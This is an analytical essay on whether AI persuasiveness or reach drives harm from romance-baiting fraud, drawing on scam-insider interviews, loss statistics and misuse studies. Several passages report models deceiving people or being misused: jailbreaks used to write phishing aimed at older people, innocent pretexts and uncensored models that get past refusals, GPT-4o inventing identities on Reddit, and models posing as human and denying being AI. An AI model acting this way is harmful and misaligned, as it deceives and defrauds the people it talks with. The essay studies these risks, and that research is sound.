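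Var(log *H*) = Var(log *N*) + Var(log *e*) + Var(log *c*) + Var(log *L*) + 2 × [Cov(log *N*, log *e*) + Cov(log *N*, log *c*) + Cov(log *N*, log *L*) + Cov(log *e*, log *c*) + Cov(log *e*, log *L*) + Cov(log *c*, log *L*)]

A covariance is positive when two factors tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. (An operation that harms nobody has no logarithm, so the breakdown covers only those that do some harm.)

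Tappin's argument amounts to claiming that Var(log *N*) is much larger than Var(log *c*). Suppose for simplicity that *e* and *L* are the same in every operation, and that reach typically differs from the average by a factor of ten and skill by a factor of two. In base-10 logs, the standard deviations of reach and skill are then 1 and 0.3, and the variances are 1 and 0.09. If reach and skill are unrelated, the variances add up to 1.09, and reach accounts for 92% of the variation in log harm.

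Suppose instead that operations with more skill also tend to have more reach, with a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.15, which counts twice in the total variance and raises it to 1.39. The share due to skill depends on the direction of cause. If skill attracts the larger audiences, it accounts for 46% of the variation in harm, up from 8%. If large operations have the money to buy better models, reach accounts for 95%. The data would look identical in both cases, so even with perfect records of reach and skill, researchers could not settle the dispute without evidence about causes.

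Negative covariance between effect per person and engagement also matters. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the method that affects each person more engages a smaller share of people, and the two differences nearly cancel. The example also limits Tappin's rule that persuasiveness varies little, which seems sound for messages of the same kind, such as two advertisements. A conversation and an advertisement may differ in effect by much more than a factor of two or three.

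### Repeated contact

The case for persistence needs a separate calculation. If a single attempt to persuade someone succeeds with probability *q*, and a fraudster makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

because (1 − *q*)^*k* is the chance that all of them fail. When *q* is 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of success and a hundred give 63%. For small values of *q*, patience is almost a perfect substitute for skill. Twenty attempts at 1% and ten attempts at 2% both succeed about 18% of the time.

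Independence means that the failure of one attempt has no bearing on the next, which is doubtful because some people would never send money to a stranger, however often the stranger asked. Suppose that 5% of targets give in to any one attempt with a probability of 20% and the other 95% never give in. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but ten attempts now persuade about 4.5% of people instead of 9.6%, and a hundred attempts persuade 5% instead of 63%. After the first few weeks, persistence gains the operation almost nothing, and it has to contact more people to find more victims.

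Each attempt can also change how the person responds to the next. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people the same kind of message about climate change. People already well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to read and became more supportive of action, while those ill disposed towards it found them tiring and became less supportive. In a long deception, the change may favour the fraudster, since trust can grow with acquaintance and make each request more likely to succeed. But a suspicious target can stop replying, so the fraudster does not fully control *k*.

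The most direct test of long contact with a persuasive chatbot found that persistence alone had little effect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

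Kalla concludes that experiments that assign people to conversations with a persuasive chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an open attempt to persuade them. That supports the critics on reach but not on persistence, because eight weeks of access to a person achieved very little. However, the chatbot could argue only when the conversation turned to the policy, so it may have had few chances to persuade in that time. A fraudster who steers every conversation towards money does not have that limit.

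### Where the argument could fail

Some evidence suggests that capability itself increases exposure. Volunteers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after their second exchange. Those who talked with AI stayed for about 6.5 exchanges, against 4.7 for those who talked with coached champion debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than the debaters, but people still stayed for 6.4 exchanges. Holding someone's attention therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from changing their mind, and a test that measures only changes of opinion would miss an improvement in it.

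Defenders of the exposure view can reply that most people drop out before a model's skill can affect them. In Chen and colleagues' trial, about 99% of the users who saw the $1 invitation never wrote a message. Of the 102 conversations that began, 73 continued to a second message, so a more engaging chatbot could have kept at most 29 more going. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms use identity checks to control who can contact whom, and that these checks will probably become stricter as AI improves. This reply is good for a chatbot that waits for visitors, but less convincing for a model that writes its own invitations and tests thousands of versions, because its skill would also affect how many people start a conversation.

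Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, uses a broad definition that includes capturing attention, and tentatively places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Linch's reason is that AI's reach and impact in the world look much smaller than its laboratory victories over experts would suggest. Tappin would attribute the same shortfall to exposure. Under Linch's definition, oddly, a model becomes more capable when its developer gives it access to more users. The narrower definition avoids this but excludes a model's ability to find and keep an audience.

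A sudden jump in skill would cause more trouble. In the invented fraud, *c* is only 1%, so it could rise a lot. If a model persuaded half of the people who replied, the same million contacts would lead to 5,000 victims and $250 million in losses. At the old level of skill, the gang would have to contact 50 million people to do as much damage.

Defenders can point out that AI's victories over human experts brought no such jump. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6 percentage points. In their donation experiment, AI raised giving by 21 pence from each volunteer's £1 bonus, against 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Both advantages are real, but a factor of three is far smaller than a factor of fifty. But the volunteers risked at most £1, and a threefold advantage in small charitable gifts does not set an upper limit on what a future model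 could do with someone's savings.

Finally, the variation that researchers have observed so far may be a poor guide to future models, or even to present ones. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it beat about 78% of the human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly had it post on the forum itself, it changed more minds than about 98% of users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, but the second suggests that laboratory studies of honest models may underestimate how persuasive dishonest ones can be, and therefore how much *c* varies.

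Defenders reply that real-world use has already provided a larger test than the experiments. Tadepalli points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use highly persuasive models, yet there is still no sign of their influence at scale. Linch also trusts the impression from the real world more than the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty. This is reasonable evidence against enormous effects on public opinion, which polls and election results would probably reveal. It is much weaker evidence about fraud, because each victim loses money in private.

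## How scripted romance-baiting fraud works

Romance-baiting gangs hide their work from the police, so researchers rely heavily on people who have taken part in it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders had no special gift for persuasion and followed scripts for weeks at a time. If such workers can take a stranger's savings, a test of a model's persuasiveness leaves out much of what makes the fraud succeed.

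### The interviews

Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 held senior or specialised positions and included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. The five victims came from a Chinese support group.

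For safety, the researchers took notes during and straight after each interview instead of recording it. They then sorted the notes by theme, such as the chain of command or the way workers passed a victim on to their superiors. Two researchers independently sorted the same subset of interviews. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

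The high kappa means that two people read the notes similarly, but it doesn't measure whether the accounts were accurate. Someone who was forced under threat to deceive strangers has an understandable reason to describe the job as copying and pasting. The sample is also not random, since workers still trapped in a compound could not safely take part. The study is therefore more reliable on how gangs organise the work, which many people described separately, than on how common each practice is.

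### From first message to fake investment

Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

In the first contact, called the hook, workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, or approach people from fake profiles on dating sites and social media. If someone replies and seems promising, the worker suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app, where the original platform can no longer see the conversation or step in.

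During the line stage, a worker spends weeks or months building trust by writing often, sharing an invented life story and taking an interest in the target's life. The invented character is usually rich, attractive and self-made. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about it. The worker brings up investment gradually, as something the character happens to be good at.

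In the sinker, the gang takes the victim's money through an investment platform it controls. The victim opens an account, which shows invented profits. The gang often lets the victim withdraw a small sum early on, then presses for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the gang keeps inventing fees or technical errors until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

The fake platform can let a victim withdraw money, which looks like proof that the platform is real and might convince even a careful person. Conversation alone cannot supply that kind of proof. The platform is also cheap to set up. One trafficking survivor reported that a copy of such a website cost a little over $200. Laboratory tests of persuasion usually measure what a model can do with words alone.

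Time helps the fraudster too. One victim refused the first offers of investment help and said they seemed risky. The fraudster praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and later asked the victim to help manage the fraudster's own account. "I fell into the trap gradually," the victim told the researchers. In a single-session experiment, the first refusal would have counted as a failed manipulation. But this is one person's account, and a sample drawn from victim support groups leaves out people who kept refusing until the fraudster gave up.

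### A division of 300 people

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that personnel officers confirmed. About 260 people (87%) worked on the first two stages. The other 40 (13%) did everything else, including running the operation, laundering money, maintaining the technology and extracting payments, so only some of those 40 talked victims into investing.

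The 87% figure comes from this one division, although the paper's summary applies it to scam labour in general. Another insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12, where all newcomers who finished training joined a team that sent scripted messages. This account fits the same pattern but doesn't confirm the percentage.

New workers needed no experience. After training, they worked from playbooks that covered how to guide a conversation, answer objections and keep an invented character consistent. Gangs enforced quotas with threats of violence and kept workers in debt by overcharging them for basic amenities. One worker's family paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar. Gangs that held workers by force probably did not choose them for their social skills, and Gressel and colleagues conclude that standard scripts and training reduced the need for such skills in individual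 workers.

### How gangs choose their targets

Building trust takes a lot of work, so gangs try to focus on people who are likely to pay. In one compound in Myanmar, workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue.

Gangs screen people by estimating their wealth from their job, lifestyle or assets, and judging their receptiveness from signs such as loneliness, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom write back or keep expressing doubts.

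Screening can make a gang look much more persuasive than it is. Suppose that 1,000 people reply to its messages and that 20 of them would eventually pay. If workers talk to all 1,000 for two months, 2% pay. If they instead drop 900 people in the first few days and manage to keep 15 of the 20, then 15% of the remaining 100 pay. The success rate in long conversations is now more than seven times as high, although no worker has become any better at persuasion. A laboratory that recruited volunteers without screening them would get a result much closer to the 2%. (Choosing people with savings also raises *L*, the average loss, which has nothing to do with how well anyone argues.)

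### Why an obvious lie can pay

*Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, analyses the economics of choosing fraud targets. It deals with a much cruder fraud than romance-baiting, the email that offers a stranger a share of a West African fortune. Most people find these emails comical, and since the story is invented, the fraudster could easily name a less notorious country.

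Herley's answer depends on the cost of labour. According to *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, the largest expense in this kind of fraud is dealing with the people who reply. Some realise what is going on and drop out without paying, after the fraudster has spent time on them. Herley calls these people false positives and those who pay true positives. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the fraudster avoids many false positives.

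An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails at no cost, and 100 of the recipients could be talked into paying $2,000 each. Each reply costs $20 in labour to handle. A plausible email gets replies from 60 of the 100 and 1% of everyone else, while an absurd email gets replies from 30 of the 100 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
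|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 60 | 30 |
| Replies from people who will not | 10,000 | 500 |
| Takings | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of labour | $201,200 | $10,600 |
| Result | $81,200 loss | $49,400 profit |

The absurd email attracts half as many victims but makes a profit, because it also puts off 95% of the people who would have wasted the fraudster's time.

More generally, let *d* be the share of recipients who could be made to pay, *t* the share of these people who reply, and *f* the share of everyone else who replies. If each victim pays *G* and each reply costs *C*, the average profit per email is

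*d* × *t* × (*G* − *C*) − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

This is positive only when

*t* / *f* > [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × [*C* / (*G* − *C*)]

The left side, *t* / *f*, measures how well the email separates likely victims from everyone else. In the example, it is 60 for the plausible email and 600 for the absurd one, while the right side is about 101.

If only 10 people in the million could be made to pay, the right side would rise to about 1,010 and even the absurd email would lose money. The fraudster would need a stricter filter, which would also put off some of the few victims. Herley shows that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can therefore cut the number of victims an attacker finds by a factor of 1,000.

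Herley also points out that small operations struggle when victims are rare, because an attacker can't make a profit without an accurate way of recognising victims, but can only learn to recognise them by finding many. A gang that already contacts millions of people has an advantage because every batch of replies helps it choose better next time. Reach may therefore produce skill, which makes it even harder to separate the two when comparing operations.

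The model shows that a crude message can be profitable, but not that scammers write crude messages for this reason. Some may be unable to write better ones. The model also doesn't imply that persuasive skill is worthless, because the absurd email is the better choice only while replies are expensive to handle. If handling a reply cost $1 instead of $20, the plausible email in the example would earn about $110,000 and the absurd one $59,000.

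Romance-baiting scams can open with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The message is believable, so many people who will never pay reply to it, and the gang then asks questions to identify likely victims. The gang can afford to handle so many replies because coerced workers cost little and a single victim may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How much money and how many workers

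According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other kind of internet crime and out of $20.9 billion in reported losses overall. This category is the nearest official match for romance-baiting, though it also includes frauds that begin with an advertisement or an investment group and involve no romance. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

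These figures are sums of what people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Analysts review complaints where appropriate, adjust the losses and remove duplicates as far as they can. Each complaint has only one crime type, so a romance-baiting victim may appear under investment fraud or under confidence and romance fraud, but not both.

The table compares some of the main types. The average is the total loss divided by the number of complaints, including those from people who lost nothing.

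| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints | Reported loss | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Technical or customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

Phishing, in which a criminal poses as a legitimate company to get passwords or other personal details, produced more than twice as many complaints as investment fraud but only a fortieth of the losses. This difference in loss per complaint supports the argument about persistence more than the view that audience size matters most, because many investment frauds involve weeks of contact with each victim. The comparison is rough, however, because complaints do not show how many people a criminal contacted,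 and a phishing message that leads to a larger fraud may be recorded under another category.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database that includes some of the FBI's complaints, so the two totals can't be added together. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, about half of them from investment scams. They have risen by nearly 430% since 2020. The FTC attributes the rise largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more, which suggests that *L* contributed a great deal to the growth in harm.

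In surveys of people who had experienced mass-market fraud, only 4.8% said they had reported it to the government or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. People reported losing about $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. To account for underreporting, the FTC (2025) estimated that the true total was between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion.

The high estimate assumes that the database contains 2% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. Dividing the reported sums by these rates gives about $8 billion in small losses and $188 billion in larger ones. The low estimate keeps the same rates for losses below $10,000 but assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

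The two reporting rates come from nine fraud cases in which researchers checked whether the people named in the case records had complained. The average loss was below $10,000 in every case, but losses of at least $10,000 make up 93% of the reported total. The estimate is therefore least certain for fraud with large losses, which matters most here. *The Scam Economy*, from the campaign group Consumer Federation of America, reaches a similarly large figure of $148.2 billion by multiplying the FBI's total for 2025 by 7.1. Using one multiplier for every loss does not remove the uncertainty, because people who lose their life savings may report it more or less often than people who lose $50.

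These figures cover only the United States. More broadly, criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked accounts in four years, according to research on cryptocurrency flows cited by Gressel and colleagues.

The number of workers in the compounds is harder to establish. Gressel and colleagues write of thousands of trafficked people. They also identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines by combining public information, undercover contacts on Telegram, charities' reports and evidence from trafficking victims. It would be unsound to estimate the number of workers by multiplying 500 sites by the 300 people in the Myanmar division, which would give 150,000, because one site can house several companies, one company can have several divisions, and some of the suspected sites may not be scam compounds.

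### Ordinary workers with other people's skill

The critics are right that fraud can do enormous harm without an exceptional persuader at most stages. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI tripled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023. According to the insiders, language models became the gangs' main tool for writing text only in 2024. Online fraud had therefore become a huge industry while most of the messages were still written by people, many of whom were coerced and had no previous experience.

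But an ordinary worker with a good script has an advantage over an ordinary persuader, because team leaders and managers refine the scripts and everyone who copies from them benefits from what others have learned. The interviews show that individual workers need little talent, not that the operation needs little skill. Comparisons between an AI model and a human fraudster should therefore treat the worker and the script as a unit. That is a much higher standard than the untrained members of the public who often serve as the comparison in persuasion experiments.

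The final stage fits the critics' argument less well. Gressel and colleagues write that participants across all 145 insider accounts stressed the role of senior specialists in extracting the money, although their list of themes counts 127 who reported systematic handovers. They attribute the handovers to the skill this stage requires. The specialist has to improvise, read the victim's emotions and answer resistance immediately, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. If this is right, persuasive ability matters most when the victim decides whether to pay, and developers who test for it are measuring something important.

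However, gangs may also hand victims over to another team because they distrust their workers. Coerced workers have reason to steal from their captors or inform on them, so it makes sense to keep them away from the money. One worker who passed victims on did not know how the next team took the victims' money. The interviews cannot show how much of the practice is due to skill and how much to distrust. A gang that let some ordinary workers complete the fraud themselves would provide a useful comparison, but none of the accounts in the study describes one.

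Records of fraud also over-represent the gangs that succeed. A gang appears in the loss figures only if it takes money from someone who then reports it, and researchers are more likely to hear about a compound that has lasted long enough for survivors to leave it. Suppose 100 gangs start with equal reach, but 90 have poor scripts and soon close. The remaining 10 all have good scripts, so their takings differ mostly because of how many workers they have and how many people they contact. A researcher who studied only these 10 would conclude that script quality hardly matters, even though it determined which gangs survived.

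The evidence on persistence has a similar weakness. Gangs spend weeks on people they have already judged to be wealthy and receptive, so nobody can tell from their results how much the weeks of contact contributed. Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but fraud records have no comparable control group.

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The $7.2 billion in losses reported for 2025 therefore includes whatever ChatGPT contributed, and does not measure what people can do without AI.

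## What language models add to fraud

A language model can increase the harm from fraud by making each conversation more persuasive, which raises *c*, the chance that someone who replies goes on to pay. It can also make conversations cheaper, so a gang can afford more of them. A persuasion test before release could detect the first effect but not the second.

### How workers use ChatGPT

The 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI said workers pasted text into ChatGPT and copied the answers back into their chats. Workers mostly used it to polish drafts (to sound like an upper-class professional, for instance), to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to draft replies based on what the victim had written. Gangs told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and 30 of the 34 mentioned using a VPN, software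 that hides a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

More automated practices were less common, reported by fewer than 35% of the insiders. Some gangs had models write varied opening messages, and some piloted having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a model that handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an API, which gives software paid access to a model. Gressel and colleagues give no prices, so it is unclear how much cheaper the workers were or how long they will stay cheaper.

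Other accounts are similar. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park compound in Myanmar, saw gangs use AI there. Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that in some centres AI already wrote and sent the first messages to potential victims.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that every scam operation the company banned from ChatGPT that year used its models mainly to save effort and work at a larger scale, and that most requests were for simple tasks such as translation. In a case OpenAI (2025) published in June, a network that probably operated from Cambodia advertised fake jobs in six languages, including Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. A scam compound would struggle to find workers who could write in both.

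A few networks were more inventive. One invited people to a WhatsApp group where an "expert" and several enthusiastic investors discussed their profits. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block, which took very little labour. A newcomer would see what looked like a crowd of satisfied customers, which is probably more convincing than a single stranger.

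OpenAI sees only what happens on its own services, and it has an interest in describing its contribution to crime as modest. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of harm. A scammer who translates a script once can send it to thousands of people, far more than the one person protected when someone checks a suspicious text.

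### Signs of change in 2026

By 2026, software companies had built AI models into products that suited scam compounds. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation for the non-profit C4ADS, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. KT Smart Translation covered more than 100 languages and included a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helped a worker pose as a technical professional. SCRM Champion brought chats from 15 platforms into one window, generated automatic replies and let one worker pass a target to another. Its maker announced in December 2025 that it was closing.

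Di Girolamo argues that these tools give gangs more potential workers as well as more potential targets, since a gang no longer has to recruit people who speak the victims' language. The investigation relied on interviews, marketing material and the products' code, so it shows what the tools could do but not how much more money a gang made with them.

Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built with American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, or roughly 1,700 a day.

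These are one worker's records, and many of the 50,000 may never have replied. Gressel and colleagues describe scam workers as managing dozens of conversations at once, so software that lets one person manage a hundred or more may have increased the number of conversations per worker by a factor of two to five. That would be a large gain, but far from the unlimited supply of artificial scammers that some security experts fear. The Associated Press reports that fear but describes no fully automated scam.

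Other operations were much smaller. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages and keep records of its workers' debts. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

The closest case to automated trust-building is a Cambodian dating scam described in Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams*, a summary of a February 2026 OpenAI report. The scam targeted Indonesian men and used "a mixture of humans using ChatGPT and API" to send romantic and sexual messages. The summary doesn't make clear whether software ran whole conversations by itself or only helped people run them.

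Gangs are also still building places to house workers. Satellite images obtained by the Associated Press show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025, which suggests that the builders do not expect models to replace people soon. Police raids could make automation more attractive by making captive workers harder to keep, even if the price of model access stays the same. In August 2026 the Cambodian government claimed to have closed every scam compound in the country, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026).

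### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win someone's trust by itself. They told volunteers they would get to know two people online over seven days. One was a person, but the other was an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Volunteers chatted with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment.

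The 22 people who completed the study trusted the AI more. The difference in overall trust had a p-value of 0.007. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The difference was clearest in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and less certain in how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05).

The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, against 18% for the human partners, or about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but one person's choice could change that. Every volunteer received both requests, so a suitable check is an exact McNemar test, which counts only people who accepted one request and refused the other. It gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but p = 0.07 if one of the four refused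 the AI.

The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity tool.

The human partners were a weak comparison for real scammers. They worked at a university, received six hours of training and took part as part of their job. A scam worker may have months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that a real gang would probably have done better. They also point out that the volunteers, who came mostly from a university community, were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims. That makes the AI's success more worrying in absolute terms, but it is little evidence of whether AI is better than a human scammer, who would also find a less experienced target easier to deceive.

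Volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, which is 2.3 to 4 times as many as they sent to the person. The AI was about 2.5 times as successful at getting them to install the app, so per message received, it did no better than the human partner and may have done worse. The extra contact may not have caused the extra installations, because volunteers may have written more to the AI for the same reason that they trusted it. One praised it as a good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive". If the AI's conversational skill led people to spend more time with it, then its capability produced the extra exposure. Repeating the experiment with the same number of messages for both partners could help to separate these explanations.

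Volunteers had to chat every day, so the experiment can't show whether an AI would lose fewer people early on than a human scammer does. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to lack of time or interest. The experiment also lasted only a week, while some romance scams last months.

A gang could benefit from an AI that is no better than an experienced scammer. If the AI did about as well at a lower cost, the gang could hold many more conversations on the same budget.

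### What models refuse to do

Criminals can only use these abilities if the model produces what they ask for. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that criminals use AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. But the paper notes that incident reports rarely specify which model the criminals used or how well its safeguards worked.

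The researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, therefore asked 14 models for help with fraud. Their scenarios covered romance scams, identity theft and messages that impersonate a company's chief executive. Each conversation consisted of 12 fixed requests that followed the crime from planning to expansion. The researchers stated a criminal purpose in one version of the requests and gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a security presentation, in another. In 20,088 evaluations, a language model then rated on a six-point scale how directly a criminal could use the answers.

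Most answers were of little use, with 88.5% scoring either 1 (a refusal) or 2 (generic information). The clearest exceptions came from two "uncensored" models, which other developers had retrained to stop refusing. These models produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of cases, compared with 5.6% for all models together. Innocent-sounding requests raised the average score by 0.86 points. With these requests, a small uncensored version of Meta's Llama had a predicted average of 3.26, while Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.45. Across the 14 models, larger or newer ones did not clearly give more help.

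In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of these results, the AI Security Institute concludes that safety alignment, not capability, determines the risk of misuse. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because a refusal scores 1 however good the answer would have been, so testing models that mostly refuse reveals little about what they could do. The researchers did not test an uncensored version of any of the most capable models, which would have shown how much capability adds without refusals. The summary also reports no upward trend with extended reasoning, but in the paper, answers with more reasoning were more helpful among the six models that could reason at length.

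The tests also concentrate on advice about committing fraud, which an established gang with its own scripts hardly needs. Its workers want translations and friendly replies, and those requests contain little that would trigger a refusal. When Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human and then asked them directly whether they were AI, none disclosed that it was. Automatic message filters have similar trouble with this kind of fraud because the conversation looks harmless. Safety training can therefore keep a beginner from getting a plan for a romance scam while doing little to stop a worker who already has one.

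### AI-written phishing

Phishing is easier to test realistically than romance-baiting because a single email can be enough to deceive someone. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested the safeguards of six leading models and found that certain attacks almost completely defeated those of several models. They then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and deceived 11%.

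That is about 12 people, so the true rate for a group like this could plausibly be 6 to 18%. Even 6% would be valuable to a criminal who can send emails for almost nothing. However, the result doesn't show that AI wrote better emails than a person would have. Heiding and Lermen put more weight on economics, arguing that models let attackers cross language barriers and build trust in conversations with many people at once.

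*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with human-written ones by asking people how suspicious they looked. One group of participants judged three AI-written emails and another judged three real phishing emails from an industry archive, with two harmless messages added to each set. The researchers chose this design because attacking real targets would raise serious ethical concerns. The ratings can show which emails look more suspicious, but they don't measure how many people would click and then pay, which determines a criminal's income.

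AI may matter most for messages that a criminal has to tailor to each recipient, since tailoring takes a person time. Mai and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate phishing messages for more than 600 British Members of Parliament. A fraudster working alone would need days to research and write that many.

### How capability can buy reach

So far, there is stronger evidence that AI makes it easier for scammers to contact people than that it makes them more persuasive. Insiders and OpenAI describe translation and drafting as scammers' main uses of it, whereas the best evidence that it is more persuasive in romance scams is an experiment with 22 people. Gangs can contact more people partly because models have become capable enough to translate well and keep up a conversation, so this evidence does not clearly show that exposure matters more than capability.

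Language models can greatly increase the harm from fraud even if nobody becomes easier to persuade. Let *k* be the cost of one conversation, including labour and model access. A gang profits from talking to someone only if the expected payment, *c* × *L*, is greater than *k*, where *c* is the chance that the person pays and *L* is the amount they lose. Suppose every victim loses $5,000 and the gang can choose among three groups of people.

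| Group | People | Chance of paying | Expected payment per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most promising | 10,000 | 2% | $100 |
| Less promising | 100,000 | 0.5% | $25 |
| Least promising | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $5 |

If a conversation costs $50, the gang talks only to the most promising group and takes $1 million from 200 victims. At $10 it adds the less promising group, which brings the total to 700 victims and $3.5 million. At $2 it talks to everyone and takes $8.5 million from 1,700 victims. Losses rise more than eightfold while the average chance of success falls from 2% to about 0.15%, so the gang would seem to have become worse at fraud if judged only by its success rate.

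This is a good argument against treating reach as independent of what models can do, but it also reveals a weakness in persuasion thresholds, because the capability that lowers *k* may be translation, speed or the ability to follow a long conversation. A new model could change volunteers' beliefs no more than its predecessor did, stay below a developer's alert threshold for manipulation and still let each scam worker handle twice as many people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue, in work that Mai and colleagues cite, that capability tests can give a wrong picture of risk when they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale.

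A better model can extend a scam's reach only so far, because scammers also need accounts. The identity documents they use to set up a false profile often cost $70 to $100, according to Gressel and colleagues. If a platform closes each profile after 50 conversations, the documents add $1.40 to $2 to the cost of each conversation, whichever model the gang uses. The gang in the example could then hardly get its cost per conversation down to $2, and it would probably leave the million least promising targets alone if its other costs came to more than about $3 per conversation.

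The last stage of the fraud may be another bottleneck. Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to keep using people to extract the money even as they automate the earlier stages. If a model supplied ten times as many trusting victims, these specialists might not have time for them all, and losses would rise less than tenfold until the gang trained more specialists or automated their work too. People could also become warier as more strangers contact them, which would lower *c* for every gang.

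### What the cost of a conversation would show

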